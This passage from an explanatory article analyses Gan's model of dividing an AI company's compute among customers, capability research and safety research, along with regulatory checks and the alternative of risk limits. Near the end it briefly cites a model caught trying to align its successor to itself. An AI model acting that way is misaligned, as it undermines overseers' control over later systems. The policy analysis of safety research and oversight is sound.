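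Gan also limits how much customers can lose. He assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers who keep a share $i$ of compute get $\sqrt{i/0.45}$ of the value they had before. The main results allow a loss of 11.5 percent of the value of service during the takeoff period, equal to about two months of average service. If customers alone pay, then

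$$\sqrt{\frac{i}{0.45}} = 0.885, \qquad i = 0.352.$$

With capability research still at 50 percent of compute, 14.8 percent remains for safety research. No milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

### What the extra safety compute achieves

The next table gives the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions about how dangerous full speed is. In the last two rows, Gan lets the shares change up to eleven times during takeoff.

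| How the company divides its compute | If full speed means 75% | If full speed means 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for safety throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, paid by customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| More for safety early on, paid by customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| The same, with cuts to capability research allowed | 50.1% | 13.4% |

The last row assumes that customers could never use more than 45 percent of the compute, which makes slowing down relatively cheap.

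The schedule that puts more compute into safety early starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers that share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, which the company reaches after about 15 months. Safety knowledge gained early provides protection at every later stage. Moving compute to safety research also takes less from customers early on, when the company has fewer chips and worse models.

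A simpler schedule achieves most of the same benefit. If safety gets 26 percent of compute for about the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, the probability of catastrophe is 52.1 percent. Compute grows eightfold over the period, so 5 percent at the end is more computing power than 26 percent at the start.

### Who should pay

Taking compute from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Taking it from customers doesn't cause this delay, and it makes the service worse immediately. In Gan's baseline, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than moving one from customers.

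But slower capability research also hurts customers. Better models arrive later, and so does the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers. How much the second delay hurts customers depends on how many of those chips can be used to serve them. For example, a data centre built for training may be poorly suited to answering people's questions.

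If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, delay would lose a lot of value, so the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research. When customers can never use more than 45 percent, the best constant division gives them the full 45 percent, cuts capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent and gives safety research 14.3 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 54.8 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

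This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, each percentage point removed delays progress less, and taking compute from capability research becomes cheaper than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. Gan thinks Anthropic may be in this position, because paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 and at least 73 percent went elsewhere. From these figures, he concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability work.

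The 73 percent includes free users, staff who use Claude for everyday tasks, and safety research. If free use was as high as Tom's Hardware estimates it could have been, training, research and internal use took 66 percent. Subtracting 6 percent of that for safety leaves 62 percent, slightly below the 64 percent limit. The true share could be higher, because free use may have been lower, or it could be lower, because of the staff's everyday use. Gan concedes that the share could be below 64 percent, but his conclusion would mostly hold, because just below the limit customers are the cheaper source only if they could use nearly all the compute that becomes available.

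The elasticity of capability research matters as much. If it is below 0.31, capability research should give up the compute, however much customers can use. If it is above 0.85, customers should give up the compute, even if they could never use more than their present share. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, 0.15 to 0.18, are below the lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a return of about 1 for language models, which is above the upper one, although their figure measures all research inputs over a longer period. Economists therefore can't yet say who should give up the compute, even if Gan's model is right in every other respect.

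If society gives up only a little service, it makes little difference whether the compute for safety research comes from customers alone or also from capability research. With good timing, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. The choice matters much more if society is willing to accept a large loss of service. At a loss of 69 percent, the best schedule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, while schedules that also cut capability research leave a 14.5 to 21 percent chance, depending on how much compute customers can use.

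### What the results depend on

The probabilities in the model are assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent "for the sake of example", and estimated in the same example that strict risk limits could lower it to around 40 percent. Gan interprets the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, then sets the productivity of safety research to match.

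Gan's model therefore assumes the benefit of safety research. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, spending early would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the remaining risk would be 43 percent. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, full speed would carry a 97.9 percent risk, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it only to 96.8 percent.

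Gan's productivity assumption also makes time look more valuable than compute. In his baseline, an extra year of learning at the 5 percent share reduces all later danger by about 64 percent. Raising the share to 14.8 percent for the whole 18 months reduces the danger at the end by about 43 percent. This agrees with Amodei's case for slowing down, but it isn't independent evidence, because Gan assumed the effect of the pause.

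The advice to spend early depends on another doubtful assumption, that a month of safety research yields as much knowledge at the beginning as at the end. In the model, as AI improves, capability research becomes ten times as productive while safety research becomes no more productive. Gan calculates that the advice can be reversed only if safety research becomes more than 3.2 times as productive, but he tests only a threefold increase. If AI agents made safety research five times as productive, half the increase for capability research, they would meet this condition. That wouldn't be enough by itself to reverse the advice, because early knowledge would still protect against more of the danger. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023 also suggests that safety research becomes more productive as models improve.

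The model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because an AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger from the most capable models continued after that, the probability of catastrophe would be 99.98 percent at full speed and still 99.25 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent.

Gan also tests a case with spillovers, in which a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If the company keeps the same shares, the danger barely changes. But better models arrive sooner, so customers lose less, and a regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety within the same limit. A regulator who didn't know would leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher. Without spillovers, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.28 points, because nearly the same rule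 is best in each case Gan tests. If Gan is right, regulators should put more effort into finding out how much safety research helps capability than into estimating how productive it is.

In this model, competitors don't respond and the company has no goals of its own. In Gan's other model, the three racing companies respond to a required safety share by doing more capability research, so a minimum safety share alone could achieve much less than these results suggest.

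### When a society should spend on safety

Economists who study growth over longer periods have reached a different conclusion about timing. In 2016, Jones modelled a society that divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled one that divides its scientists between raising consumption and building a stock of safety technology. In both models, society shifts resources toward safety as it gets richer, provided that extra consumption loses value quickly enough.

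To see why, suppose that an extra dollar is worth $1/c^2$ to someone who consumes $c$ dollars. Giving up 1 percent of consumption then costs that person

$$0.01c \times \frac{1}{c^2} = \frac{0.01}{c}.$$

When income doubles, the sacrifice hurts half as much, but staying alive is no less valuable. A richer society should therefore be willing to spend a larger share of its income on safety.

In Gan's model, the value customers get from service is the square root of its quantity, $Q$. An extra unit is worth $1/(2\sqrt{Q})$, so giving up 1 percent of service reduces that value by $0.005\sqrt{Q}$. This loss is 41 percent larger once service doubles, so it makes sense to spend on safety before then. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the models' assumptions about the value of consumption.

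Gan gives two other reasons for the difference. In his model, the danger ends after the takeoff period, so safety research has less left to prevent as time passes. What researchers learn also depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If the part of safety research that uses compute instead improved with the square root of total compute, growth in compute would no longer favour spending early.

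The conclusions may also apply to different periods. A society could spend a growing share of its income on safety over several decades and still be right to concentrate its safety work at the start of a dangerous 18-month period.

In a 2026 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster technological development can reduce total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. Gan's distinction between state risk and step risk follows theirs. In his model, slowing capability research would by itself increase the danger if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as he assumes, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models and learn too little in the extra time.

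### Checking what the chips are doing

Regulators have several ways to check how a company uses compute. Gan cites studies that found that compute can be detected and counted, that compliance with rules on large training runs can be verified by monitoring chips, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Companies would need better records before these checks could work. Anthropic tells investors that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels.

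A minimum amount of compute for customers is fairly easy to define, but a company could get around it. For example, it could sell compute to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Auditors with extensive access would check compliance, and whistleblowers would have protection.

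Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, since a lot of research is both. Suppose a rule raises a company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, and all 20 points are supposed to come from capability research. Capability research would drop from 50 to 30 percent, which by Gan's equation cuts the pace to 77 percent of what it was. If the company instead relabels 15 points of capability research as safety, capability research really drops only to 45 percent, and the pace only to 95 percent.

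The AI Futures Project wants to discourage companies from using the required safety compute for capability research by making them publish the results of all research done with it, along with nearly all the code. A company that used the compute for capability research would then be helping its competitors too, so that research would have the same commercial disadvantage that safety research already has.

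That removes much but not all of the incentive to cheat. The company has to use the compute for published research either way, so it may still prefer a capability result that everyone can use to a safety result that earns nobody any money. It could also choose research that mainly helps developers with the same kind of chips or data as its own.

Even at honest companies, researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods because publication would reveal them, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for others. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors check whether the research is about safety, estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights, and adjust the minimum accordingly. Auditors would then have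 to make the judgments that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

The US government may also need a new law to set a minimum for safety compute. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation and that nobody has used the most likely candidates, such as the Defense Production Act, to control the pace of a technology. This is only a blog comment, but the group acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. The White House Accord doesn't require any compute to go to safety research.

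### The case against a fixed share

Nobody has good evidence that a quarter or a third of compute is the right share for safety research. Anthropic's compute cost almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a quarter would come to about $4.5 billion a year, more than six times what the company seems to spend on safety compute now. If its safety staff stayed the same and the elasticity of safety research output with respect to compute were one half, output would be 2.5 times as high. With an elasticity of 0.15, output would rise by only about a third.

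The AI Futures Project itself thinks a constant division of compute is worse than well-run limits on risk. Holding capability research to a small constant share gains most of the extra time while models are still weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and better models can help with alignment. In Gan's model, the best share also changes over time, but safety compute is highest at the start. The disagreement is partly about how much more productive safety research will become, so lawmakers who fixed a schedule now would have to guess.

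Compute is also a poor measure of some useful precautions. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself. The company should stop using that model until it has a good remedy, but a safety minimum gives it no reason to do so. The minimum also doesn't reward a company for choosing a more expensive design whose reasoning people can read. Properly isolating the test environments would have prevented much of the harm in the 2026 incidents and needed hardly any chips.

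Under the group's preferred system, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Even at that limit, three companies would together create about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over 17 months. Assessors also can't yet measure risk nearly that precisely. Senior staff at Anthropic couldn't agree whether the risk from their own models was "low" or "very low".

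The AI Futures Project recognises that companies would pressure assessors to declare their models safe, and that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share is better in this respect because the same number applies to every company, and a company that ignores it is easier to catch.

A low minimum avoids many of the objections to a high one. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent of all compute, so that little would be lost even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Anthropic appears to be close to that level already, based on the one week of data it has published. Other companies might have to make larger changes, but they haven't published enough to tell. If auditors also tracked capability and compared what safety teams found before and after an increase in their compute, they could begin to estimate how much the extra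 compute helps safety research and how much it speeds up capability.
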